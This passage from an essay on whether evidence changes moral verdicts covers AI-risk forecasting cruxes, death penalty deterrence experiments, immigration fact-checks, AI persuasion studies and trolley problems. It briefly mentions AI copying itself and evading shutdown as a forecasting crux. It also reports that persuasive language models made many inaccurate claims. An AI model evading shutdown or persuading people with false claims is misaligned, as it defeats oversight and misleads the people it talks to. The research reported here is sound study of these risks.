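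Even that 5% depends on whose probabilities are used. Weighted by Yael's probabilities, the possible rise to 30.5% and fall to 19.4% average 22.9%, which is where Yael started, so Yael should expect no convergence. Using Blake's probabilities, the gap should shrink by 1.8 points, because Blake thinks Yael will probably get the reassuring answer. The two are therefore expected to converge only to the extent that Yael is expected to be wrong about the crux.

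When people disagree this much, no single question is likely to do far better. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%, since otherwise the forecast should already be higher. Timing is also a problem because evaluators could report dangerous abilities at any point, which would drive Blake and Yael further apart, but nobody can be sure that the answer is no until the end of 2030.

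### Whose evidence counts?

The two sides mostly had different cruxes. For each event, the table gives each group's median forecast of catastrophe if the event happened by 2030, followed by the median if it did not. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
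| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

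A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's fear, but it wouldn't change the median sceptic's view. Many sceptics had never found the theoretical arguments for the danger convincing, so answering those arguments wouldn't reassure them further. They wanted evidence of AI systems doing something dangerous.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants were mostly reasoning about evidence rather than showing tribal loyalty. If people whose judgment you trust become worried, they have probably seen evidence that would worry you too. You learn much less when someone you think reasons badly changes their mind. The median sceptic gave a change of mind among alignment researchers a likelihood ratio of about 1, much as Ben would treat a good result from a trial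 that he thought could not fail.

Participants also drew opposite conclusions from some possible events. The organisers asked how the chance of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten participants said catastrophe would be more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some reasoned that such growth would require AI that people could control, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Growth that fast would therefore not be enough to settle their disagreement.

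### The next thousand years

The groups were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included AI causing human extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The figures are medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%.

| When at least one of these happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
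|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome and the sceptics gave 30%. The two groups are closer here partly because the forecasts cover a wider range of outcomes, which explains much of the change. Even for the period before 2100, the concerned group's forecast of a very bad outcome was less than five times the sceptics', whereas their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The longer period explains the rest, because the sceptics expected most of the harm to come after 2100. They also thought AI would not displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the concerned group said 2045.

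This agreement is real, but it does less to resolve the argument over slowing AI, because someone who expects the danger after 2200 can reasonably leave most of the precautions to people who will know more about it.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the groups had not engaged with each other properly. That seems mostly wrong, since each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other did, though some participants still felt misunderstood. Different expectations about the years to 2030 also explained little, as the weak cruxes show. Longer-term expectations explained more. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that led to killing people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

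The remaining explanation was a difference in worldview that went beyond AI. Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future usually fail at some step. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. One of them said the groups had chosen different defaults, with sceptics listing what must go wrong for humanity to die out and the concerned listing what must go right for it to survive.

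Some invented numbers show how much this choice can matter. If extinction requires five independent steps, each with a 25% chance, its probability is about 0.1%. If survival requires five independent safeguards to work, each with a 95% chance, the probability of failure is about 23%. Neither calculation looks absurd, and the results are close to the two groups' medians. Arguing about any one step or safeguard would leave most of the gap in place, because the larger disagreement is over whether to list the steps needed for extinction or the safeguards needed for survival.

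### When the forecasts came due

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the forecasts on them. The tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

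These results favour the experts' view of AI progress, but they don't show that the experts were better forecasters overall. The experts also expected more progress in climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simply predicting that nothing would change.

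The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-run risks. This is partly because the accuracy score combined subjects as different as hydrogen prices and mathematics benchmarks, and most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Someone who foresaw the Olympiad result may well deserve more trust about AI in 2030, but it is unclear whether they also deserve more trust about extinction by 2100.

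Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

By 2026, experts and superforecasters had moved closer together on what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the summer of 2025. The question asked what level AI would reach by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'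 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which reduced the gap between them by about half.

On some questions, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts did. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, which both groups thought 80% likely, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The survey defined it as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. Even these forecasts may have been cautious, since both groups expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

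Some forecasters have moved their predictions in both directions as evidence came in. During 2025, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario of very rapid AI progress, moved their predicted dates for general AI later, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026). In 2026, two of them moved their dates earlier. The project's mid-year *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its timelines slightly.

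### Capabilities and catastrophe

The 2026 survey doesn't show that the dispute over extinction is ending too, because the results that the institute highlighted include no forecasts of catastrophe. Its panel of experts also differs from the concerned group of 2023, since it includes economists and industry leaders. Superforecasters expected general AI slightly sooner than the experts did, but they were more optimistic about it. About 70% of them thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of experts.

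The 2023 groups had also agreed about AI's future capabilities while disagreeing greatly about the risk of catastrophe. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. As the last row of the earlier table shows, news that AI had solved novel mathematical problems would barely have changed the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe, and the concerned group's median was lower with that news than without it.

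Faster progress should still worry some sceptics. Several had argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough, and one said they would think very differently about the risk in later centuries. Shorter forecast timelines weaken that argument, but not the sceptics' other reasons, such as their doubt that AI would want to kill everyone.

For a short-run result to change a long-run forecast, people have to agree on how the two are connected. The theorems on convergence rely on a stream of shared observations, but whether the catastrophe happens is only one observation. A safe century is only 1.25 times as probable on the sceptics' final forecast as on the concerned group's. A catastrophe is about 170 times as probable on the concerned group's forecast, but few or no people would be left afterwards to revise their views. All other evidence is indirect, such as evaluations and accidents,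 and the two groups often interpret it differently.

The 5% figure comes from 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly, so it is weak evidence of how far AI researchers in general would converge. It also depends on what participants thought would change their minds, and they were not very consistent about this. When asked how likely catastrophe would be if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events, the concerned group gave a median forecast of 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them then lowered their forecasts because governments were paying attention. Real events may therefore change people's forecasts more than they expect.

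The two sides may be able to agree on some policies without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. In terms of Ann and Ben's thresholds, a cheap precaution such as testing models for dangerous abilities could be worthwhile at 0.12% as well as at 20%. A long halt to AI development would have much larger downsides, such as delaying new medicines, and someone who accepted a halt at 20% could sensibly reject it at 0.12%.

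## Do people change their verdict when their factual beliefs change?

The AI risk forecasters barely changed their forecasts, so their debate couldn't show how a changed forecast affects a person's verdict. For evidence to change a verdict, it has to change what someone believes, and the new belief has to change what they think people should do. Ben might not believe a favorable report on the kidney trial, and better evidence might help with that. But if he believed the report and still opposed payment, better evidence wouldn't help.

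The death penalty is the best case to start with because psychologists and pollsters have studied opinions about it for decades. Much of the public argument is about whether the threat of execution deters murders that a long prison sentence would not.

### What people say they would do

Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 residents of northern California, of whom 58.8% supported the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and 10.4% were undecided. Most knew little about the relevant facts, and most said their attitude would stay the same if their belief about deterrence turned out to be wrong. When asked for reasons, people tended to endorse every reason on their own side, which suggests that the reasons came after the attitude.

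National polls from the same period look different. Radelet and Akers (1996), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, cite a 1986 Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans supported the death penalty, but only 51% said they would still support it if new evidence proved that it did not deter murder. In 1991 the figures were 76% and 52%. Radelet and Akers conclude that belief in deterrence is a major reason for public support. That seems right, since without that belief support would have fallen from a large majority to a bare one. But about two-thirds of the supporters in 1991 said they would not change their minds, so most of them had some other reason, or thought they did.

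The other reason for supporting the death penalty could also be a prediction. In 1991, support fell to 53% when Gallup offered life imprisonment without parole as an alternative, about as far as it fell when Gallup asked people to suppose that the death penalty doesn't deter murder. Radelet and Akers point out that people often believe, wrongly, that a murderer who escapes execution will soon be free. Someone with that belief could decide that the death penalty doesn't deter murder and still support executions as a way to keep murderers off the streets.

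All these answers are predictions about oneself, which can be wrong, so it is better to give people the information and see.

### Giving both sides the same studies

Two experiments, run 35 years apart with almost the same materials, tested whether people change their verdict when their factual beliefs change. Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the first in 1979. Guess and Coppock ran the second with a better design and reported it in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018).

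According to an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that did not. For each study, students first saw only the result, then a description of the method and criticisms of the study. After each step, they rated the change in their views on a scale from −8 to +8.

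At first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both reported moving in the direction of whatever they had just read. After reading only the result in favour of deterrence, supporters reported moving 1.3 points towards the death penalty and opponents 0.4. After reading only the result against deterrence, supporters reported moving 0.7 points away from the death penalty and opponents 0.9. The groups diverged only when they read the details, which gave them grounds for discounting the study they disliked. Supporters rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study at +1.5 and the anti-deterrence study at −1.6, while opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points towards the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points against it.

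This became one of the most famous results in the psychology of belief, but it has two weaknesses. Every student read the same mixed evidence, so the study had no comparison group. Lord and his colleagues also asked students how much their views had changed, and people tend to answer such questions by restating their view, as Roy Moore's supporters did. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure exactly with 118 people and got the same pattern, with even larger effects. But no replication that measured people's views before and after reading found that the two sides had moved apart on average. Some individuals do become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but Kuhn and Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that this was infrequent.

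Guess and Coppock corrected the design by assigning the evidence at random. Each participant read two reports, each of which found that the death penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that the data showed no clear pattern. According to the article's *Errata*, there were 686 participants, including 287 supporters and 395 opponents. All participants then rated their belief about deterrence and their support for the death penalty from 1 to 7, so the experiment measured both steps, from evidence to belief and from belief to verdict.

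The table gives the estimated difference between reading two reports that the death penalty increases crime and reading two that it reduces crime.

| | Belief that the death penalty reduces crime | Support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 0.96 points | 0.68 points |
| Opponents | 1.02 points | 0.23 points |

Supporters and opponents changed their factual beliefs by about the same amount, and in the direction of the evidence. But supporters changed their verdict by about 0.7 points for every point their belief changed, while opponents changed theirs by about 0.2 (the second column divided by the first). We would expect this if many supporters want executions partly to prevent murders, while many opponents object to the state killing people even if it prevents murders.

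The scale may exaggerate the difference. Opponents who read one report on each side gave the death penalty an average of about 1.8, close to the bottom of the scale. Someone who went from hating it to strongly opposing it might still have circled 1. The scale hid less of supporters' movement when the evidence went against them, which is when they moved most. Each report that the death penalty increased crime lowered their support by about a third of a point, while favourable reports hardly raised it. The effects were weaker ten days later but had not disappeared.

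A smaller study got the opposite result. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010) takes its name from Thurgood Marshall, the Supreme Court justice who thought that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. The researchers gave 187 undergraduates information on one side or the other. Opponents became less opposed, and supporters did not change significantly. The information covered the death penalty in general, so it may have addressed different reasons. I put more weight on the larger, randomised experiment, but the contrast it found between supporters and opponents clearly doesn't always hold.

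### What the real research on deterrence shows

These experiments used invented reports with clear conclusions. Real research on deterrence has given people much less reason to change their verdicts. In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States between 1933 and 1969 had prevented eight murders. One of his students later estimated about eighteen. Other researchers found that executions had no effect, or that they led to more murders.

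The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed more than three decades of this work and concluded that it was "not informative" about whether the death penalty raises, lowers or has no effect on murder rates. None of the studies accounted for the punishment murderers would otherwise receive, although the question is whether execution deters more than a long prison sentence does. The studies also had to make assumptions about how potential murderers judge their chances of execution. Even researchers find those chances hard to calculate, since states had executed only 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976.

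Specialists had been more confident than this. Radelet and Akers asked 70 current and former presidents of three American associations for the study of crime and law what the research showed. Of the 67 who replied, about 84% said the death penalty does not lower the murder rate, compared with 41% of the public in 1991. But the National Research Council warns that failing to find an effect is different from finding that there is none.

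Evidence this weak has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should leave both sides roughly where they started. The long dispute over deterrence is therefore poor evidence that people ignore facts. The National Research Council also noted that deterrence is only one of the considerations that matter. Others include the risk of executing innocent people and whether courts apply the death penalty fairly.

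### When the verdict shapes the belief

In May 2015, Nebraska's legislators overrode their governor's veto and abolished the state's death penalty. Supporters of abolition said the penalty was wrong and did not deter crime. The governor said it was consistent with Catholic teaching and good for public safety. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto use this example in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* because neither side admitted any conflict between what was right and what worked. There is no obvious reason why the two should match, since a person could think that executions are wrong but save lives.

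Few people seem to condemn a practice while believing that it works well. In one of the studies Liu and Ditto published in 2013, 1,567 visitors to a research website answered questions about the death penalty, harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects, stem cell research and the promotion of condoms in sex education. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, participants rated how wrong they considered each practice even if it achieved its aims, and then estimated its costs and benefits. On all four issues, the people who most strongly condemned a practice regardless of its results also expected the worst results. For example, those who thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented disease were more likely to think that condoms don't work very well.

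A correlation like this could arise because people condemn what they think is harmful, and answer carelessly when a question asks them to set the harm aside. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which they measured people's views of the death penalty, gave each person an essay arguing that it was either inherently right or inherently wrong, and measured their views again. The essays did not mention deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other harm or benefit. People who read that the death penalty was wrong came to see it as more immoral, and also to think that it prevented less crime and was more likely to kill innocent people. The other essay moved both kinds of belief in the opposite direction.

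The experiment shows that a moral argument can change a factual belief, but it doesn't show how. Some readers may have made the mistake of adjusting the facts to fit their new opinion. The argument may have led others to think about wrongful convictions for the first time in years, and they may have reasonably raised their estimate because of what they remembered.

Barron, Becker and Huck found a similar effect in a preregistered experiment with more than 1,800 Americans. Thinking about values pushed the factual beliefs of left and right further apart. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto argue that people first come to see an issue as a moral one, then develop factual justifications for their moral view, and then hear those justifications repeated by others who share it.

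This complicates the swap test. Ben may oppose the kidney market because he thinks it is unlikely to work, or he may think so because he already found the idea of buying kidneys repellent. In the second case, a successful trial could correct his estimate without changing his opposition. Factual beliefs and moral verdicts probably influence each other in most people, since Guess and Coppock changed verdicts by changing beliefs, and Liu and Ditto changed beliefs by changing verdicts.

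### People who say that nothing would move them

Some people say their verdict doesn't depend on the facts. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) found that 64% of a sample of Americans opposed genetically modified food. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks. Taken at face value, these answers mean that no evidence about safety or crop yields could change the verdict of about 45% of the whole sample.

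Fewer people probably hold such a view than this question suggests. Royzman and colleagues (2020) argued in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Foods "Morally Absolutist"?* that most of the people it counts as absolutists are not, and object mainly because they expect the food to do harm. Someone who thinks genetically modified food is dangerous may not be able to take seriously a question that tells them to assume it isn't. Participants had the same trouble with the supposedly harmless story of Julie and Mark.

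Baron and Leshner had already found something similar about absolute values in general in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). People who said they would never trade a value for anything else often made exceptions when the harm was small or improbable enough, or after trying to think of counterexamples.

So people who say "never" often mean something closer to "not for any reason I can think of". This may be true of some of the 21% of Americans in the kidney survey who opposed payment at every increase in transplants the survey asked about. But the research doesn't show that absolute opposition is always an illusion. A person can admit one far-fetched exception and still oppose every policy a government is likely to propose.

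### Correcting facts about immigration

Outside the death penalty, research on immigration provides the clearest cases of people changing a factual belief but not their verdict. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, gave people the true figure in seven survey experiments over eleven years. Participants' estimates became more accurate, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed.

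Barrera and colleagues (2020) got a similar result in *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*. In a study of 2,480 voters during the 2017 French presidential campaign, they showed some groups misleading claims about refugees by the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, others the correct official figures, and others both. The claims were highly persuasive. Voters who also saw the correct figures knew more afterwards, but they were no less inclined to agree with Le Pen's conclusions or to support her. Barrera and colleagues suspect that the corrections helped Le Pen by drawing attention to immigration, even though the figures didn't support her claims.

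These results are weaker evidence against the power of facts than they first appear, because people's views may never have depended on the number of immigrants. Someone worried about wages or crime can learn that immigrants make up 14% of the population instead of 30% and still be worried. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) gave Americans five statistics about what immigrants are like as well as how many there are. This improved attitudes to legal immigrants, especially among people who had begun with negative views, and the effects were still there a month later.

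Guess and Coppock's other two experiments fit this mixed picture. One took place in June 2016, shortly after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Among Americans who saw no evidence, 69% wanted stricter gun laws. The figure was 72% among those who saw a chart linking strict laws to fewer gun deaths and injuries, and 62% among those who saw a chart linking them to more. In the other experiment, people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Among supporters of a rise, those who saw two videos in favour wanted a minimum wage about $3.10 an hour higher than those who saw two against. Among opponents, the difference was $1.30. The videos were meant to persuade, so they may have changed people's values as well as their beliefs.

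### Arguing with an AI system

An AI system can ask people why they hold a belief and respond to their reasons, which a printed correction cannot do. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this approach in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and the evidence that convinced them, and then to discuss it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

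Many psychologists had thought that people hold such beliefs because of psychological needs, so evidence wouldn't persuade them. The experiment suggests that many believers had never heard a good answer to their particular reasons. But it concerned only factual beliefs, and a person who stops believing that the government staged the September 11 attacks does not necessarily change their mind about what ought to be done.

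In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured the policy opinions of 76,977 people in Britain who talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between a third and a half of the effect of a conversation remained.

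This doesn't show that verdicts follow the facts, because many of the models' claims were wrong. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and in the most persuasive setup about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. After a conversation like this, Ben could drop his opposition to payment because he had come to believe something false about kidney sellers. He and Ann would then agree, but not because evidence had settled their disagreement.

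Support for political candidates is harder to move. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), an AI model argued for Kamala Harris with people who leaned towards Donald Trump before the 2024 American election, and moved them about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for the opponent.

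Guess and Coppock measured a factual belief and the verdict that might depend on it in the same people, but none of these three studies did. A large change in opinion after a conversation could come from a new prediction, a new way of classifying the policy, or a moral consideration the person had overlooked. Conversations contain all three, and the models' heavy use of facts makes a new prediction a likely cause but doesn't rule out the others.

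### How much of this is bias?

Some of what looks like stubbornness in these experiments is reasonable. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, MacCoun (1998) distinguishes biases that violate standards of good reasoning from those that do not. Given their prior beliefs, the students in the 1979 experiment could have been reasonable to rate the unwelcome study lower. Jern and colleagues showed that it could even have been reasonable for the students' views to move further apart.

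That defence covers people who doubt the evidence, but not Liu and Ditto's readers if they lowered their estimate of deterrence merely because an essay had convinced them that executions were wrong. The wrongness of a punishment is not evidence about how well it works. People who accept the evidence and keep their verdict, as many opponents of the death penalty did, need no defence, because they may have a different reason for it.

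People rarely respond to contrary evidence by becoming more convinced of their original view, a reaction known as backlash. Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects across three experiments, and 23 were in the direction of the evidence. They also cite Wood and Porter, who tried to reproduce an earlier backlash result with 36 variations and succeeded with only one. Another well-known study found that white Americans became more supportive of the death penalty when they learned that it falls disproportionately on black Americans. *Revisiting white backlash* had nearly three times as many participants and did not reproduce that result.

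This reassurance has limits. A minority may have moved the wrong way even if the average did not, and people who calmly read a summary for a researcher may react differently when an opponent is insulting them. *Confronting Core Issues* notes that recent experiments have concentrated on prominent issues and widely shared misinformation, which may not be what a given participant cares about most.

People generally change their factual beliefs when they get clear evidence, though usually by less than the evidence would justify if they trusted it completely. Their verdicts change only partly in response, and the amount depends on whether the belief was one of their reasons for the verdict. Even a small average change can matter politically. In the 1991 Gallup poll, almost a quarter of Americans said they supported the death penalty but would stop supporting it if it did not deter murder.

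## What is left to dispute when the predictions agree?

Suppose the regional trial has led Ann and Ben to the same predictions about how many transplants there will be, how many sellers will be in pain five years later, and how many will be back in debt. Ann still supports payment and Ben still opposes it. Similarly, many opponents of the death penalty still opposed it after raising their estimate of its deterrent effect. Ann and Ben can still dispute how to judge simple cases, and which of those cases the kidney market should be grouped with.

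Philosophers study judgments about simple cases by stipulating the facts, to isolate the feature behind each judgment. If Ben condemns a real kidney sale, he may be reacting to the seller's poverty, the risk of infection, the broker's fee or the sale itself. In an invented case, he can remove these one at a time and see whether he still objects.

The best-known invented cases are trolley problems, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed in the following decade. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In Loop, the bystander diverts the trolley onto another track, as in Switch, but the five survive only because the body of a man on that track stops it. Intervening kills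 one person and saves five in all three cases, so anyone who accepts the facts and still judges the cases differently must care about how the death comes about.

### How far do people agree about simple cases?

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers to these cases from 70,000 visitors to a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The three cases ranked in the same order in all 42 countries.

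The percentages themselves varied a good deal. Americans were among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice someone, while people in China and Japan were among the least willing in Asia. So two people can agree that pushing the man is worse than diverting the trolley and still disagree about whether either is permissible. Ann and Ben may both rank a free gift of a kidney above the rich woman's sale, and her sale above the debtor's, but disagree about which of the three are acceptable.

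Some of the variation may reflect what people are willing to admit. Other studies had found that people have less trust in someone who says they would sacrifice one person for five. Saying this is riskier where lost friends are hard to replace, and Awad and colleagues did find less support for sacrifice in such societies. The correlation between support for sacrifice and how easily people form new relationships was 0.67 in Switch and 0.64 in Footbridge. The researchers also suggest that social pressure could change what people actually believe. Their sample was far from representative, since about a third of participants were young, college-educated men. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* also found high acceptance of sacrifice in trolley problems among a farming population in Nicaragua.

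People agree less about how much a wrongdoer's intentions matter. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and the others were Los Angeles and a rural community in Ukraine. Participants heard about a man who took someone's bag, poisoned a village well, hit a person or broke a food taboo. In some versions he acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it.

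Across all the societies, a deliberate or motivated act multiplied the odds of a one-step harsher rating by five. The factor was 20 for theft but only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and Ukraine, and made no significant overall difference among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. But people in nearly every society largely excused a man who hit an attacker in self-defence, or who hit someone to reach a bucket he needed to put out a fire. A man's sincere belief that hitting weak people is good for them did not excuse him in any society.

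But participants may not all have been judging the same case. Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, doubts that ideas such as "bad person" and "on purpose" are similar enough across cultures for researchers to compare the ratings as numbers. The Yasawans gave almost the same mild rating to everything, perhaps because they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft in the story took place among strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know each other. Many of them also find it more acceptable to steal from a tourist resort than from a fellow villager. Barrett replied that different interpretations of the stories might account for some or even all of the variation.

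People who interpret a story the same way may still predict different consequences. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes how people in Madagascar treat incest as a disaster even when the couple didn't know they were related. They believe it will bring catastrophe on the whole community. Villagers do consider intentions when judging other wrongs. Someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident apologises and replaces it, while someone who breaks it on purpose faces a village assembly and has to pay extra.

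Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, use this example to argue that no known society ignores intentions altogether. They add that many rules requiring a killer's family to pay even for an accident are meant to compensate the victim's family. Such rules determine who should bear the loss, which is a different question from who deserves blame. Some apparent disagreement about values is therefore a difference in prediction, or in which question people are answering. It is hard to explain all of it this way, since people in Los Angeles almost completely excused a man who poisoned a well by honest mistake, while people in several other places hardly excused him at all.

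### Can evidence discredit a moral judgment?

Ben can learn from a survey how many people share his judgment, but not whether it is right. The 19% who would not divert the trolley might be correct. Evidence can, however, show what influences a judgment. Suppose a wine critic gives the highest scores to the bottles with the highest price tags, even after an experimenter secretly swaps the tags. Some of the scores may happen to be right, but they are no longer a reason to believe anything about the wine.

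Philosophers call the moral version of this a debunking argument. A *Glossary* for a course in moral psychology quotes a summary of its logic by Königs (2020). When people judge two similar cases differently, they take this as a sign that the cases differ morally. If it turns out that their judgments were responding to something with no moral significance, they lose that reason to think so. The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene apply this to trolley problems:

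1. People are much more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man.
2. This is because harming someone at close quarters, with one's own hands, provokes a strong emotional reaction.
3. Whether a person kills with their hands or with a switch makes no moral difference.
4. So the difference in people's judgments is not evidence of a moral difference between the cases.

Singer supports the second step with an argument from evolution. For most of human history, people could only hurt each other up close, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so it would not be surprising if they had evolved a powerful reaction to pushing someone and none to flipping a switch.

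Greene's own evidence for the second step began with brain scans, published in 2001. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" dilemmas such as Footbridge than impersonal ones such as Switch. People who approved of personal harm took 6.8 seconds to answer on average, compared with 5.0 seconds for those who disapproved, as if they first had to overcome an emotional reaction. But the personal dilemmas included some that hardly anyone finds difficult, such as whether to push an unpleasant boss off a building, which people quickly rejected. When Greene's team left these out, the difference in response times was no longer reliable.

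Later evidence is stronger. In 2009, Greene and his colleagues found that people object more to a killing when the force comes from the killer's own muscles. Bago and more than two hundred co-authors repeated those experiments in 45 countries and found the same effect in every cultural group they compared (*Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, 2022). But physical force can't be the whole explanation. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. A bystander can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but it will then crush someone standing beside it. Kamm thinks this is permissible, even though the push kills someone.

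The 2009 study also found that people who doubted the man's body would save the five were more likely to condemn pushing him. Like the participants who didn't believe Julie and Mark's act was harmless, they hadn't accepted the stipulated facts, so their objection rested partly on a prediction.

The main weakness of the argument is its third step. No brain scan can show that the use of one's hands is morally irrelevant, because that is a moral judgment, as Singer and Greene both accept. Someone who condemns pushing might say that it uses the man as a mere tool, and that the emotional reaction is how people notice this. They would then have to explain why most people accept Loop, which also relies on a man's body to stop the trolley. That is an ordinary philosophical challenge, and its strength does not depend on brain scans.

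The conclusion also leaves open which judgment to give up. In *Lecture 06*, Butterfill quotes a cautious version by Kumar and Campbell, who say only that people should stop drawing a moral distinction between the cases. Singer and Greene would do this by accepting that it is right to push the man. In 2008, Thomson instead concluded that the bystander may not divert the trolley either.

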